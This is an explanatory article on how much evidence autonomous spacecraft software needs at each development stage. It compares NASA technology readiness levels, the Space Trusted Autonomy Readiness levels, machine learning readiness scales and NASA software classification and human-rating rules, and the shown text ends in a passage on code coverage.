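# Assurance of autonomous spacecraft: how much evidence each stage needs, from first simulation to flight-qualified software

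## Spacecraft autonomy and what has to be shown about it

An autonomous spacecraft makes some of its own decisions in flight. Under the older and still common arrangement, people on the ground study the spacecraft's data, choose what it should do next, and send a list of timed commands for the onboard computer to execute. An autonomous spacecraft instead receives a goal and some limits, and its software works out the actions. NASA's Deep Space One probe, launched in 1998, carried an early program of this kind. Since then, software has picked rocks for Mars rovers to photograph, steered probes past comets and guided a landing on Mars. Each time, somebody first had to judge whether there was good enough evidence that the software would behave correctly. The field has no settled rule for how much evidence is enough or how early in development engineers should have it.

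### What onboard autonomy does and why it exists

People in the field disagree about what "autonomy" means. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research and Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from AIAA, the American professional society for aerospace engineers, begins its definition by acknowledging that any discussion of autonomy probably involves a dispute over the term. A working group of the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, settled on "some level of decision-making authority that resides within the system". *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) adopts that wording and adds that operators only ever lend this authority, giving the spacecraft a bounded set of decisions it may make and carry out without asking. That set is the spacecraft's delegated authority. For example, a rover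 might have authority to choose its path to a hilltop but not to choose a different hill.

An automated spacecraft computer fires a thruster at 14:05 because a command list gives that time, while an autonomous one works out whether and when to fire it. Autonomy does not require machine learning. Much autonomous flight software consists of rules that engineers wrote by hand, and the AIAA authors warn that learned components bring verification problems that a project should weigh against their benefits.

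Distance is the oldest reason for having spacecraft make decisions on board. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, depending on the planets' positions. A landing on Mars takes about seven minutes from the top of the atmosphere to the ground, and as Hobbs and colleagues note, it is over before news of its start can reach Earth. Farther out, the delays run to hours, and Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026) note in *Planetary Exploration 3.0* that narrow bandwidth and intermittent contact also make it hard to control a spacecraft from the ground.

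Closer to Earth, the main problems are contact time and staffing. A satellite in low Earth orbit passes over any one ground station in roughly ten minutes, and operators cannot command it again until it reaches another. Satellite numbers are growing faster than ground-station coverage, and Hobbs and colleagues judge that the traditional practice of staffing one control room per spacecraft cannot keep up.

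Some of these reasons for autonomy are stronger than others. A Mars lander cannot do its job without autonomous software, so its designers compare the software with having no mission. A satellite operator who automates collision avoidance to save on staff is replacing people who already do the job, and can fairly ask for proof that the software does it as well as they do.

### Four decisions, in order of what a mistake costs

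Choosing a rock to photograph is a low-risk decision for a spacecraft to make on its own. NASA's AEGIS software (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) searches images from a rover's navigation camera for rocks that match criteria set by scientists, then takes a close-up. If it chooses badly, the mission wastes some time and power photographing an uninteresting rock. A less obvious risk is that a fault in the program could interfere with other software on the same computer. Scientists who use the images also need to know that the selection has not biased their conclusions.

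Pointing a satellite comes next. A satellite that faces the wrong way may turn its solar panels away from the Sun or its antenna away from Earth, or expose a delicate sensor to direct sunlight, but it usually has some hours of battery to recover. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) think that early experiments with neural network control of spacecraft have probably focused on pointing because rotation involves three degrees of freedom rather than the six of full motion, and because a mistake is easier to survive.

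A rover that drives itself can slide into sand or tip over, and nobody is there to rescue it. But standing still is nearly always safe on Mars, so if a drive starts to go wrong, the rover can stop before things get worse.

Failures are most serious during docking and landing. A spacecraft that docks too fast damages both vehicles, and a collision in orbit creates debris that can strike satellites outside the mission. Landing failures usually harm nobody else, but a lander cannot pause its descent to replan, whereas a docking spacecraft can back away until the last moments.

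The order depends on how much time remains to undo an error and how far the damage spreads. It has little to do with how hard each decision is. Picking an interesting rock, for example, may well take subtler judgement than keeping a docking approach on course.

### Verification, validation, qualification and certification

Engineers use four terms for the work of showing that a system is fit to fly, and the satellite that Hobbs and colleagues tested for their 2026 paper illustrates the differences between them. It was a CubeSat, a small satellite built from ten-centimetre cubes, and a neural network chose where it pointed. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of the mission's specified direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

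Verification means showing that a system meets its written requirements. NASA's Systems Engineering Handbook lists four methods: test, analysis, inspection and demonstration. A test uses a prototype or the finished product and yields data "at discrete points" under controlled conditions. The handbook treats simulation as a form of analysis, so a thousand simulated orbits in which the sensor never comes within 45 degrees of the Sun would count as analysis rather than a test.

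Validation means showing that a system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. A system can pass verification and still fail validation, because its requirements may be wrong. The CubeSat's two requirements can conflict. If the Sun comes within 15 degrees of the sensor's target direction, every direction within 30 degrees of the target is less than 45 degrees from the Sun, so no controller can satisfy both requirements. Verification would record a failure, but only someone who knows what the sensor is for can decide which requirement should give way.

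A requirement that looked sound on paper can also prove wrong in flight. Engineers on OSIRIS-REx, NASA's mission to collect a sample from the asteroid Bennu, planned to navigate the touchdown with lidar, which measures distance by laser. The first close images showed a surface much rockier than anyone had expected. The lidar system's specification assumed a smoother asteroid, so meeting it did not show that the system would work at Bennu. Ono and colleagues report that the team judged the lidar method too risky and replaced it with an experimental one that relied on camera images.

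Qualification is the part of verification in which engineers test a design at the edges of the environment they expect, to show that it still works with margin to spare. For a reaction wheel, the spinning disc that turns a satellite, this means more heat, cold and vibration than the flight should bring. For the network that commands the wheel, someone has to decide what counts as extreme, perhaps a fast initial tumble or a sensor that returns stale readings. NASA requires qualification once per design, however many copies fly, as long as the design does not change. It is easy to check whether the design of a metal part has changed. A network retrained on new data has the same code and runs on the same computer but may behave differently, so it is hard to see how its old qualification could simply carry over.

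Certification is an audit in which an authority examines the accumulated evidence and decides whether the design may fly, without necessarily running any tests of its own. AIAA describes the result as confidence shared by the designer, the operator and the certifying authority, and ties the rigour of the whole process to how critical the function is.

### Trustworthiness and trust

Operators are not obliged to use autonomous software just because it has been certified. A system's trustworthiness is its actual competence at its task, given how much authority it has and what its actions could cause. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the system when something is at stake. Operators may trust software too much and use it in situations it does not suit, or trust it too little and take on extra work by leaving good software switched off.

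Research surveyed by Hobbs and colleagues in 2022 suggests that people's trust in machines does not follow the evidence very closely. People tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose faith quickly after an error. A pilot in one study expected that a single mistake would lead most pilots to turn a system off. People under a heavy workload will rely on an automated aid even if they do not trust it. The engineer who builds a docking controller, the tester, the operator on shift and the customer waiting for the result must all be convinced, and each has something different to lose.

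Evidence must therefore uncover faults while there is time to repair them, which makes the system more trustworthy. It must also reach operators in a form that brings their trust into line with what the system can do. A test report that no operator understands may be good at exposing faults but do little to inform operators' trust.

### Technology readiness levels

Space agencies measure a technology's maturity on a common scale, the technology readiness levels (TRLs). NASA devised the scale in the 1970s and settled on the present nine levels in the 1990s. An appendix to *NPR 7123.1D*, NASA's rules for systems engineering, covers the scale, and the US Air Force and the European Space Agency have also adopted it. The table illustrates each level with the history of terrain-relative navigation, which compares camera images with a stored map during descent to work out where a lander is. The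 history comes from a NASA guide that Hobbs and colleagues summarised in 2022.

| TRL | What exists at this level | Terrain-relative navigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Early ideas for pinpoint landing |
| 2 | A concept and a possible use | A list of benefits and desired performance |
| 3 | Proof of concept by analysis and experiment | Trials on images from earlier Mars landings |
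| 4 | Parts that work together in a laboratory | Offline runs, some on data from a sounding rocket |
| 5 | Parts that work in a realistic environment | A prototype computer with off-the-shelf hardware |
| 6 | A prototype in a realistic environment | Real-time runs on many scenes from helicopter flights |
| 7 | A prototype in the operational environment | A flight on a rocket that takes off and lands vertically |
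| 8 | The finished system, qualified | A finished unit, ready for installation in the spacecraft |
| 9 | Success in actual missions | The 2021 landing of NASA's Perseverance rover |

Perseverance landed within 5 metres of its targeted spot. So the scale can describe an autonomous function well, at least one like terrain-relative navigation, which estimates the lander's position. That position has a physically correct value, and engineers on a helicopter can measure how far off the estimate is.

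Agencies have also adapted the scale to software in general. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a table from its Earth science technology office, describes hardware and software separately at each level. On a page archived in 2017, NASA acknowledged that information systems need more precise categories than the basic definitions offer. U.S. Department of Defense (2023) guidance also treats software separately. The handbook by ECSS (2017), which writes Europe's space engineering standards, links each level to the development status of the software. Development status is a fair measure of whether a program is finished, but a poor one of whether it decides well.

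In 2022, Hobbs and colleagues gave three reasons why the scale fits autonomy poorly. First, engineers can track a component's size, weight and power consumption as it matures, but decision software has to be judged by its choices across a range of circumstances that nobody can fully list. Second, the scale is based on the assumption that a human with values and a sense of context is in control, and it does not cover the transfer of authority from that person to a machine. Third, no laboratory fully reproduces space, while trials in orbit are expensive and mistakes there can be grave.

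That last reason applies to thrusters as much as to software, so it is not enough on its own. The point about circumstances seems the strongest. For a valve, the "relevant environment" of technology readiness levels 5 and 6 means pressure, temperature and radiation, and a test chamber can reproduce much of it. For a docking controller, it means a set of situations involving lighting, approach angles, failing sensors and a tumbling partner spacecraft. Hardware test results are also a better guide to nearby conditions. A bracket that holds at 10 and 20 degrees will hold at 15, but AIAA warns that in autonomous systems a slightly different state can lead to a drastically different action. A system reaches level 9 after one successful mission, even if it met few of the situations that could have made it fail.

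For this reason, Hobbs and colleagues proposed the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness (STAR) levels, a scale meant to supplement the TRLs rather than replace them.

### Maturity and consequence

Readiness levels measure how mature a system is, not how serious its errors would be. A rock picker and a docking controller can both be at level 6, but nobody would ask for the same evidence before letting them act. The consequences of error therefore need to be rated on a separate scale.

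The US military's system safety standard sorts harm into four categories by injury, environmental damage and financial loss. A loss under $100,000 is negligible, one from there to $1 million is marginal, one up to $10 million is critical, and anything above that is catastrophic. The scale separates a wasted photograph from a lost satellite, but it puts a wrecked planetary rover in the same category as a human death. AIAA argues that expensive, unrepeatable missions need much the same level of assurance as those that put lives at risk, even when no one is on board.

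Engineers usually rate risk by combining severity with likelihood, but likelihood is hard to apply to autonomous software. An engineer can measure a pump's mean time between failures, whereas a trained network normally gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so the inputs that make it fail are fixed in advance. AIAA doubts that likelihood is a useful measure for such systems, and suggests that a substitute may have to differ from one kind of software to another. Even if likelihood were useful, the bands in common use would be too wide. In one NASA risk guideline, the lowest of five bands covers every probability up to 20 per cent, so a docking system that fails one time in ten would fall in the same band as one that fails one time in a million.

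As a system matures, its tests should become more realistic, moving from simplified equations to flight computers, real sensors and finally space. When the consequences of an error are more serious, there should also be more tests, in worse conditions, with closer scrutiny of the results. NASA follows this second principle when it sorts payloads into four risk classes, A to D, and uses the class as a starting point for deciding how formal the verification should be.

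The consequence of a failure also depends on circumstances, which engineers can change without changing the code. NASA first sent AEGIS to the Opportunity rover in December 2009, almost six years after the landing. The rover had long since completed its primary mission, so its team could accept a risk that they would have refused in the first month.

### The trust gap

Autonomous systems have had too little testing for people to trust them, and people don't trust them enough to allow much testing. Hobbs and colleagues named this problem the "trust gap" in 2026. The realistic trials that would persuade an operator could also lead to the loss of a spacecraft if something failed.

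When a robot falls over on the ground, its engineers can improve their simulation and try again the same afternoon. Spacecraft engineers have far fewer chances to learn this way. Launch opportunities for Mars come every 26 months, and the American campaign there took 22 missions over several decades to arrive at its present rovers. A voyage to the moons of Saturn takes about ten years, and Ono and colleagues conclude that learning from one mission to the next at that distance would take centuries.

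According to Hobbs and colleagues, traditional checks on spacecraft software mostly establish that the code runs correctly on the flight computer, and they often use recorded data. Recorded data does not change in response to the software's commands. If the software orders a left turn, the next reading still shows whatever the satellite did on the day of the recording, so the test cannot show where a series of such commands would have led. A project can complete many tests like this and still have almost no evidence about the software's decisions. Closed-loop tests can provide that evidence, because each command changes the state of a simulated or real spacecraft and the software must then deal with the result.

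Permission to test an autonomous system in orbit need not require as much trust as permission to operate it, so some flight evidence can be gathered before the system is trusted for operation. Pointing experiments have gone ahead on small satellites, where a mistake was survivable. Docking two real spacecraft has no first step with equally low risk. Hobbs and colleagues therefore proposed in 2022 that a real satellite should practise its approach to a partner simulated by a computer on the ground, so that an error could not cause a collision between them.

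## Readiness levels: how much correctness each stage is asked to show

The Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness (STAR) levels, which Hobbs and colleagues published in 2022, are a nine-step scale. The seventh step is practising an approach in orbit against a simulated partner. The scale came out of the interagency partnership whose definition of autonomy it adopts. The partnership's earlier report, *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, called for a safe environment in which to develop and test autonomous spacecraft. To write the levels, the group compared existing readiness scales for algorithms, manufacturing, commercial products, human factors and machine learning. Its members then drafted their own definitions and looked for what the drafts had in common.

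Each STAR level describes a system on four dimensions. Assurance is how far developers have shown that the autonomy performs correctly. Context covers the role the autonomy will play and how close it has come to its intended environment. Implementation is the maturity of its code, and operations is the maturity of the arrangements between the autonomy and the people who run it.

### Assurance, level by level

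The table gives the assurance requirement at each level and the setting in which developers gather the evidence.

| STAR level | Evidence of correct behaviour | Where developers gather it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some thought about risks or limitations | On paper |
| 2 | A list of performance measures and safety concerns | Simulations with simplified physics or clean data |
| 3 | A demonstration that the algorithms basically work | Low-fidelity simulations of the core functions |
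| 4 | Results from a relatively small set of scenarios, but enough to characterise reliability, safety and ethical use | An integrated simulation that need not run in real time |
| 5 | Proof-of-concept runs in real time with highly realistic inputs | Drones or air-bearing tables that imitate spacecraft, or playback of mission data |
| 6 | Code and interfaces that meet all qualification criteria, after tests with nominal and off-nominal inputs | A relevant computer, such as a "flat sat" (spacecraft electronics wired together on a bench) |
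| 7 | Tests of specific use cases, perhaps with runtime assurance, an onboard check on the controller's commands | A prototype in orbit, or in a close imitation of orbit |
| 8 | Passes in every formal test needed to qualify for space use, including stress tests of plausible off-nominal situations | The spacecraft that will use the autonomy |
| 9 | Successful operations in multiple programmes | Real missions, with continuous monitoring |

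At level 2, a team only has to list its safety concerns. It doesn't have to test them at level 3, so level 4 is the first that requires safety to be measured. Tests with faults and bad data become compulsory at level 6, by which time the implementation dimension requires code written to flight standards. A controller that copes badly with a failed sensor is much easier to change at level 3, so a prudent team would test such faults well before level 6.

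Developers can reach level 5 either by flying drones that respond to the controller's commands or by playing back recorded mission data, which does not respond. Hobbs, the lead author, and colleagues later argued for a stricter standard, in 2026, under which every phase of testing would be closed-loop, so that the controller's commands affect what happens next. A controller that reached level 5 on recordings would have had closed-loop testing in the level 4 simulation and realistic inputs afterwards, but never both at once.

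Level 9 is stricter than its NASA counterpart because it requires success in more than one programme. Perseverance's landing alone would not be enough. AEGIS, the rock-selection software, has a better claim, since NASA has used it on Opportunity, Curiosity and Perseverance. The rule suits software that many missions share, but a one-off system, such as a landing program written for a single moon, could never get past level 8, however well it worked.

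Requirements on the other dimensions grow too. Implementation starts with a mathematical idea and no code, moves through research code and prototypes, and reaches flight-standard code at level 6. Under context, level 5 requires developers to determine how much computing power, memory and input data the autonomy needs to respond in time. Operations starts at level 1 with the idea that a user might delegate some bounded authority, and level 2 adds users' concerns. By level 5, an interface must let operators see what the autonomy perceives and how it reaches its decisions. Level 8 requires testing the operators to confirm that they understand the system well enough to direct it.

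### An imaginary docking controller

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the levels with a hypothetical company that wants to service satellites. Its chaser spacecraft must approach a target and dock with it. A neural network controls the chaser and is trained by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error with a numerical reward.

At level 2 the company has decided to judge the controller by fuel use and time taken, and has listed some hazards. It trains a first network in a simulation that treats the chaser as a point with mass but no size or orientation. The point follows the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a standard linear approximation of how one spacecraft moves relative to another in a nearby orbit. Researchers look at rough plots of the results. The simulation can expose wasteful or reckless approaches, but without orientation it cannot show whether the docking ports would meet.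 At level 3 the company adds orientation and recognizes that it will need runtime assurance to keep the network within bounds.

By level 4 the simulation is a detailed model of the spacecraft that includes the physics of contact. Operators watch demonstrations and say which data they would want on their screens before accepting an approach as safe. The description of level 4 omits the number of scenarios, although that number is the core of the assurance requirement at this level.

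At level 6, the company has chosen the spacecraft and installed the controller on its actual hardware. The whole system runs under realistic time limits, with nominal and off-nominal inputs "representative of expected conditions of use". That wording is awkward because accidents often result from off-nominal conditions that nobody expected. The example doesn't list any such conditions.

In the level 8 example, two real spacecraft carry out approach, close operations and docking, one phase at a time. Before each phase, the chaser plans its actions and requests permission from its operators. After each docking, the operators undock it and move it away, and it starts again from another angle or in different light. Varying the angle and light is sensible, but the assurance definition at this level also calls for stress tests of off-nominal situations, and the example includes no stuck thruster,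 failed camera or tumbling target.

The levels also don't cover the chaser's change from needing approval at every phase to proceeding without it. Through the end of level 8, the chaser has not carried out any phase near a real partner without approval, and level 9 assumes operational success. A project that followed the example closely would collect its first evidence about unsupervised docking during missions that depended on it.

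### Nine steps of trust

A separate scale of nine trust readiness levels measures people's confidence in the autonomy. The designer finds the concept acceptable at level 1 and understands how the system performs its task at level 2. A tester reaches the same understanding at level 3 and extends it at level 4 to several kinds of task, including conditions that could provoke errors. Operators assess the system from level 5, first in a simulated environment, then in a relevant environment (6) and an operational one (7). At level 8 they see it across many conditions, including some known to make it fail. The system reaches level 9 when the whole community of operators accepts and understands it.

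The two scales form the axes of a chart. High trust in an immature system indicates overconfidence, and low trust in a mature one indicates underconfidence. The chart is useful because it shows excessive trust as a fault in the programme rather than as progress.

The trust steps are hard to apply to a neural network. From step 2 onwards, the system's performance must be understandable, which Hobbs and colleagues explain as "traceable and logical". Few people could trace a trained network's choice of thrust back to a reason. This requirement no longer appears when Hobbs and colleagues take their docking controller through the nine steps. The controller's simulated performance is "as expected" to the designer at step 2, and after that it is only acceptable to one group after another. Either a network cannot pass step 2 as defined, or "understandable" means something weaker, such as predictable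 in the cases tested.

Operators are also not required to watch the system in conditions known to break it until step 8. People tend to lose faith in automation quickly after an error, so operators who have seen the system work well through steps 5 to 7 may find it hard to keep trusting it after the first failure. It would probably be better to show them some failures in simulation at step 5, when nothing is at stake.

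Universal acceptance at step 9 depends partly on who the operators are. In the studies reviewed, older people tended to trust automation more, and experts in the automated task tended to trust it less. Experienced operators could therefore keep a system at step 8 when novices would have moved it to step 9.

### What counts as sufficient

The STAR levels set no numerical thresholds. They do not specify how many scenarios are "sufficient" at level 4, what the qualification criteria are at level 6, which off-nominal situations are "plausible" at level 8, or how many programmes level 9 requires. One team could run 20 docking scenarios and another 500, and both could claim level 4. That undercuts consistent comparison among technologies, which the STAR paper describes as one of the main reasons for having readiness levels.

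One reason to leave numerical thresholds out is that the same scale has to cover both a rock picker and a docking controller. Another is that a defensible threshold would require agreement on an acceptable failure rate and on the situations the system will meet, which doesn't exist for autonomy in general. NASA's technology readiness levels have no numerical thresholds either, and engineers have used them for decades. For hardware, though, the mission's environmental requirements supply the missing numbers, while the reviewer of a docking controller has no comparable list of situations.

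In their 2026 testing framework, Hobbs and colleagues refer to defined qualification criteria between phases of testing but give no thresholds. They report what their own CubeSat team ran, from thousands of simple simulations down to eight tests with hardware, but do not argue that eight hardware tests were enough.

The levels also leave out the consequences of failure, although the 2022 paper discusses them at length. It reproduces the US military's risk matrix, which rates a frequent but negligible mishap as medium risk, and an improbable but catastrophic one the same. It also suggests that a project with less tolerance for risk could apply more rigorous verification and validation, or give operators several modes with wider or narrower safety margins. None of this changes what a level requires. The level 4 wording is the same for a rock picker and a docking controller, so a reviewer has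 to decide, without guidance from the levels, that "sufficient" means more for docking.

The military standard offers one way to help that reviewer. It rates software by combining severity with how much control the software has, from no safety impact to autonomous control. A project could set that rating before testing began and write down what "sufficient" would mean for it. The number of scenarios would still be a judgement, but the team would have made it before seeing the results.

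Some of the trouble is in the drafting. The implementation text for level 7 repeats the text for level 3 word for word, describing algorithms that "are maturing" and early prototypes that developers have coded. But the code already complies with all flight standards by level 6, so a literal reading has the project going backwards just before its trial in orbit. This is almost certainly a copying error. Level 7's assurance text, which requires only tests of specific use cases, also reads like a step down from level 6. It closely follows the paper's own summary of level 7 on the machine learning scale, which introduces use cases when engineers join a model to a larger system.

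Levels 6 and 8 both involve qualification. At level 6 the code and interfaces have "fully met qualification criteria", and at level 8 the autonomy has passed all the formal tests that qualify it for space. The two statements are consistent if level 6 refers to the software on a bench and level 8 to the software as part of a particular spacecraft, but the definitions do not make this distinction. If level 6 means full qualification, a project must finish it before the orbital trials of level 7, even though it would learn from those trials which conditions to qualify for. If level 6 means only partial qualification, a partly qualified controller may fly first, within limits that keep a mistake survivable.

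### Machine learning levels and the cost of a change

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) sets out a separate scale for machine learning, with ten levels from 0 for first principles to 9 for deployment. Lavin's group, which included people from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, borrowed from spacecraft practice but judged the full NASA process excessive for most machine learning. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on classifying AI readiness automatically, still cites the scale.

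A system moves up a level only after a review, and the review panel is broader at higher levels. At level 0, the head of the research team can review the work alone. At level 8, representatives of everyone with an interest in the product go through each requirement and its validation. Developers write down their verification and validation steps at level 2 and must complete them by the level 5 review. At level 6, they test the system with deliberately altered inputs and with data from new sources.

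Level 7 tests include metamorphic testing, in which engineers change the inputs in a known way and check that the outputs relate to each other as expected. For example, a tester of a pointing controller might rotate the whole scene, Sun and target together, and check that the commanded direction rotates with it. This method suits decision software particularly well because the tester doesn't need to know the ideal command in either case. Level 8, called "flight-ready" even for software that never leaves the ground, adds a period in shadow mode, when the software runs on live data but is not allowed to act.

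Neither STAR nor Lavin and colleagues put a number on "enough". Lavin and colleagues attach a card to each technology that records its level, results and known limits. Their sample card, for software that sorts images of brain tissue, gives level 4 and accuracy above 97 per cent on five main types of brain cancer. It also states that a change of imaging source will require complete retraining and that a human expert must take part. A docking controller's card could state how many scenarios it had passed, from what distances and in what light. Reviewers could then compare two controllers at level 4 without agreeing on a universal threshold.

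The scale also sends a deployed system back to level 7 or earlier if any of its components is modified. Hobbs and colleagues summarise this rule in an appendix but did not include it in the STAR levels. Their level 9 calls for continuous monitoring, "especially if the autonomous system continues to adapt after deployment". A docking network could therefore earn level 9 in several programmes, be retrained, and keep its level even though it now makes different decisions.

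The omission will matter more if operators start to update networks in flight. Hobbs and colleagues (2026) expect that periodic updates trained on new data may replace the present practice of training a network on the ground and then freezing it. They add that nobody has yet established the steps for verifying such updates.

Spacecraft developers would be mistaken to copy the rule exactly, however. Level 7 for machine learning means integration tests, many of which run automatically whenever the code changes. Level 7 on the STAR scale means a prototype in orbit or something close to it, and few operators would pay for a new flight trial after every small retraining. If the retrained network still does the same job, the closer equivalent seems to be returning to level 6 and running the full set of tests on flight-like computers. An update that delegated more authority to the spacecraft would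 be a better reason to repeat the trial in orbit.

### Putting the scale to use

Hobbs and colleagues called their levels a starting point in 2022 and asked for reports of their use, "whether successful or problematic". Hobbs's next programme shows how hard it can be to assign a level. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-year Air Force Research Laboratory effort to build neural network controllers for satellites that inspect other satellites. The team added runtime assurance and an interface through which an operator could choose a controller and set its limits. It flew the controllers on drones that imitated satellites and timed them on processors suitable for space. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues did not assign the result a STAR level and wrote that more research is needed to determine which level fits.

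By the published definitions, closed-loop flights on drones look like level 5 assurance, and the processor tests cover part of the context requirement at level 6. Space Force personnel commented on the interface as it developed, but the team left studies of how well operators understood the system for later, so it could claim only about level 4 for operations. The STAR paper has no rule for combining unequal dimensions into one level, but Lavin and colleagues give a system made of several parts the level of its least mature part. Applying that rule here would put the whole programme at level 4. That seems right for anyone deciding whether to hand over authority, since an operator who cannot understand the controller cannot step in when it goes wrong.

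By 2026 the lead author had gone back to the older terms. That year's testing framework cites the STAR paper on trust, but Hobbs and colleagues describe a controller's progress in ordinary technology readiness levels. They give no reason, but it may be because sponsors and reviewers already know the NASA scale.

Readiness levels also don't measure how much authority a spacecraft has. Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, propose a separate scale for this, from 0 to 5. Phillips also co-wrote STAR. At level 0 a spacecraft can do nothing on its own except enter safe mode, where it keeps power and waits for instructions. At level 3 it handles faults without approval but submits mission plans to the ground. At level 4 it carries out its plans and reports afterwards, and at level 5 it sets its own mission parameters. Baker and Phillips wrote the scale mainly for lawmakers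 and the public, and concede that it gives designers little help.

In the docking example, a chaser that asks permission before every phase behaves much like a level 3 spacecraft, and one that docks and then reports is at level 4. The evidence gathered at STAR level 8 therefore supports less authority than the finished system would have. If a project stated the controller's maturity level alongside the level of authority it held during the tests, whoever signs the approval could see the mismatch.

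A framework from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space, has had a more practical trial. *Adapting a Trusted AI Framework to Space Mission Autonomy* describes how the framework was used on two Jet Propulsion Laboratory projects that planned to rely on AI for critical autonomous tasks, and how it changed considerably as a result. Hobbs and colleagues reported in 2022 that applying the framework to an example of AI-based autonomy also showed that a science mission needs the trust of its own science team and of the wider community of researchers who will use the data. The STAR trust scale stops at the operators, so it has no step for either group.

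## What space agency rules require, and what developers report doing

The STAR levels require more evidence as a system matures, regardless of how much harm its mistakes could cause. Space agencies' binding software rules instead base their requirements mainly on the harm the software could cause, and each project decides when in development to meet them.

### NASA's software classes

NASA's software engineering requirements, *NPR 7150.2D* (NASA, 2022), are in force until March 2027 and sort software into six classes. Class A covers software for human spaceflight, class B covers software for uncrewed spacecraft, and class C includes mission support software. Most research code falls into class D or E, and class F covers office and business systems.

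The project manager assigns the class based on how NASA uses the software, how critical the system is to major programmes, how much people depend on it, how complex it is and how much NASA has invested. If two classes seem to fit, NASA requires the higher one. Engineering and safety officials must both agree with the choice, and NASA's Chief Engineer settles any dispute.

The class determines who may write the software and how thoroughly they must document it. Class A software must come from an organisation rated level 3 or higher on the Capability Maturity Model, an industry scale for how disciplined a developer's processes are. Class B normally needs level 2, and NASA sets no rating for the lower classes. In classes A to C, developers must link each requirement to the design and code that carry it out, to any hazard it concerns, and to its tests and defects. Class D developers can leave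 out the links to design and code, and NASA lists no links for class E.

The strictest testing requirement applies to safety-critical components, whatever their class. Separately from the classification, the project manager and the safety organisation decide whether each component is safety-critical, using criteria in NASA-STD-8739.8, the agency's software assurance and safety standard. Tests of a safety-critical component must achieve 100 per cent modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a strict measure of code coverage. The component's cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through its code, must be 15 or lower. It must also follow twelve design rules, including that it must start up in a known safe state and that no single software event may set off a hazard.

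Research code is therefore exempt from the coverage rule only if nothing hazardous depends on it. In guidance on an earlier revision, NASA required all safety-critical software to be in class D or higher, so a class D experiment could in principle be safety-critical. It would then need the same coverage as a crew capsule's flight software.

NASA requires independent verification and validation, in which people outside the project check the software, based on the importance of the whole project. The requirement covers category 1 projects, the top tier, and category 2 projects whose payloads are in the two strictest of the four payload risk classes. A mission directorate can also select other projects. A cheap research payload usually goes without it, even if its software is difficult to verify.

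NASA employees must comply with NPR 7150.2D. Contractors, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, must comply only as far as their contracts specify. A project can ask for relief from a requirement if it gives its reasons and evaluates the risk, and a designated technical authority decides whether to grant it. If granting relief would put people at risk, they or their official spokesperson must formally agree.

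### Crewed spacecraft

NASA's human-rating standard, NASA-STD-8719.29, requires some autonomy. NASA's *HR-39*, a handbook page on one clause of the standard, explains that a crewed spacecraft must be able to perform, without help from Earth, any function whose loss would be catastrophic. The accompanying guidance extends this to cases where the crew is absent or incapacitated, so designers who distrust autonomous software can't leave decisions about these functions to a person.

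The crew also need a way to overrule the software. NASA's *Software Certification in Human-Rated Missions*, a checklist of the evidence needed for certification, includes tests of the abort, inhibit and crew override functions. NPR 7150.2D requires an operator to take at least two independent actions to override a safety-critical function, so that a single slip does not trigger an override. The checklist also compares the time a crew procedure takes with the time a fault needs to cause harm, since a 40-second override cannot prevent harm that occurs within ten seconds.

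The software therefore has to keep operating if the crew do nothing and hand over control if they intervene. Testing these behaviours separately would not be enough, because the difficult part is the handover, when the crew take control of a spacecraft partway through a manoeuvre.

For fault tolerance, the checklist requires evidence that redundant paths are independent of each other, and fault injection under worst-case conditions. Its AI entries require developers to show that someone approved every use of AI in the flight software before deployment, and that any confidence level displayed with a critical decision is correct. If a controller reports 95 per cent confidence, it should be right about 95 per cent of the time. Checking that would take many realistic cases, but the checklist doesn't specify how many.

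The handbook's guidance on autonomous operation has the same gap. It calls for simulations and tests showing that the software can handle "all nominal and off-nominal scenarios" without human intervention, which no finite test programme can show. NASA's exact figures, such as 100 per cent coverage, a complexity of 15 and two actions for an override, apply to the structure of the software and do not measure how often its decisions are right.

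### One pointing program in two roles

Suppose an engineer writes a program that chooses which way a spacecraft points. If the program flies as an experiment on a small research satellite, and the satellite's ordinary control software can take over at any time, it would probably be in class D. If the same program keeps a crew capsule facing the right way during the engine burn that brings the crew home, it is in class A and safety-critical.

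| Duty | Research payload | Crew capsule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's rating | None | Level 3 or higher |
| Links from requirements | To hazards, tests and defects | Also to higher-level requirements, design and code |
| Code coverage | No fixed figure | 100 per cent MC/DC |
| Independent verification | Only if the project's category or a directorate requires it | Almost certainly |
| Fault injection | The project decides | Part of the certification checklist |
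| Loss of contact with Earth | No human-rating duty | Must keep working, even with an incapacitated crew |

If the program were the main pointing software on an uncrewed science mission, it would be class B and need nearly the same documentation as the capsule. The coverage rule would depend on whether a pointing error could cause a hazard.

The experiment's success would not qualify the program for the capsule. Under NPR 7150.2D, engineers who reuse software must verify and validate it to the same level as a new component with the same job. They would have to add the missing links to design and code, then write tests to reach full coverage. This is reasonable, since months of pointing a small satellite reveal little about an engine burn. But it also makes building trust gradually expensive, because evidence from a cheap first flight covers only a small part of what the next role requires.

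### Code coverage and neural networks

MC/DC was designed for decisions that programmers write out as conditions. For example, a rule might put a spacecraft into safe mode if its battery is low and its sensor has lost the Sun. A tester has to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the battery low, and one with only the Sun lost. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the second and third tests would expose the mistake.

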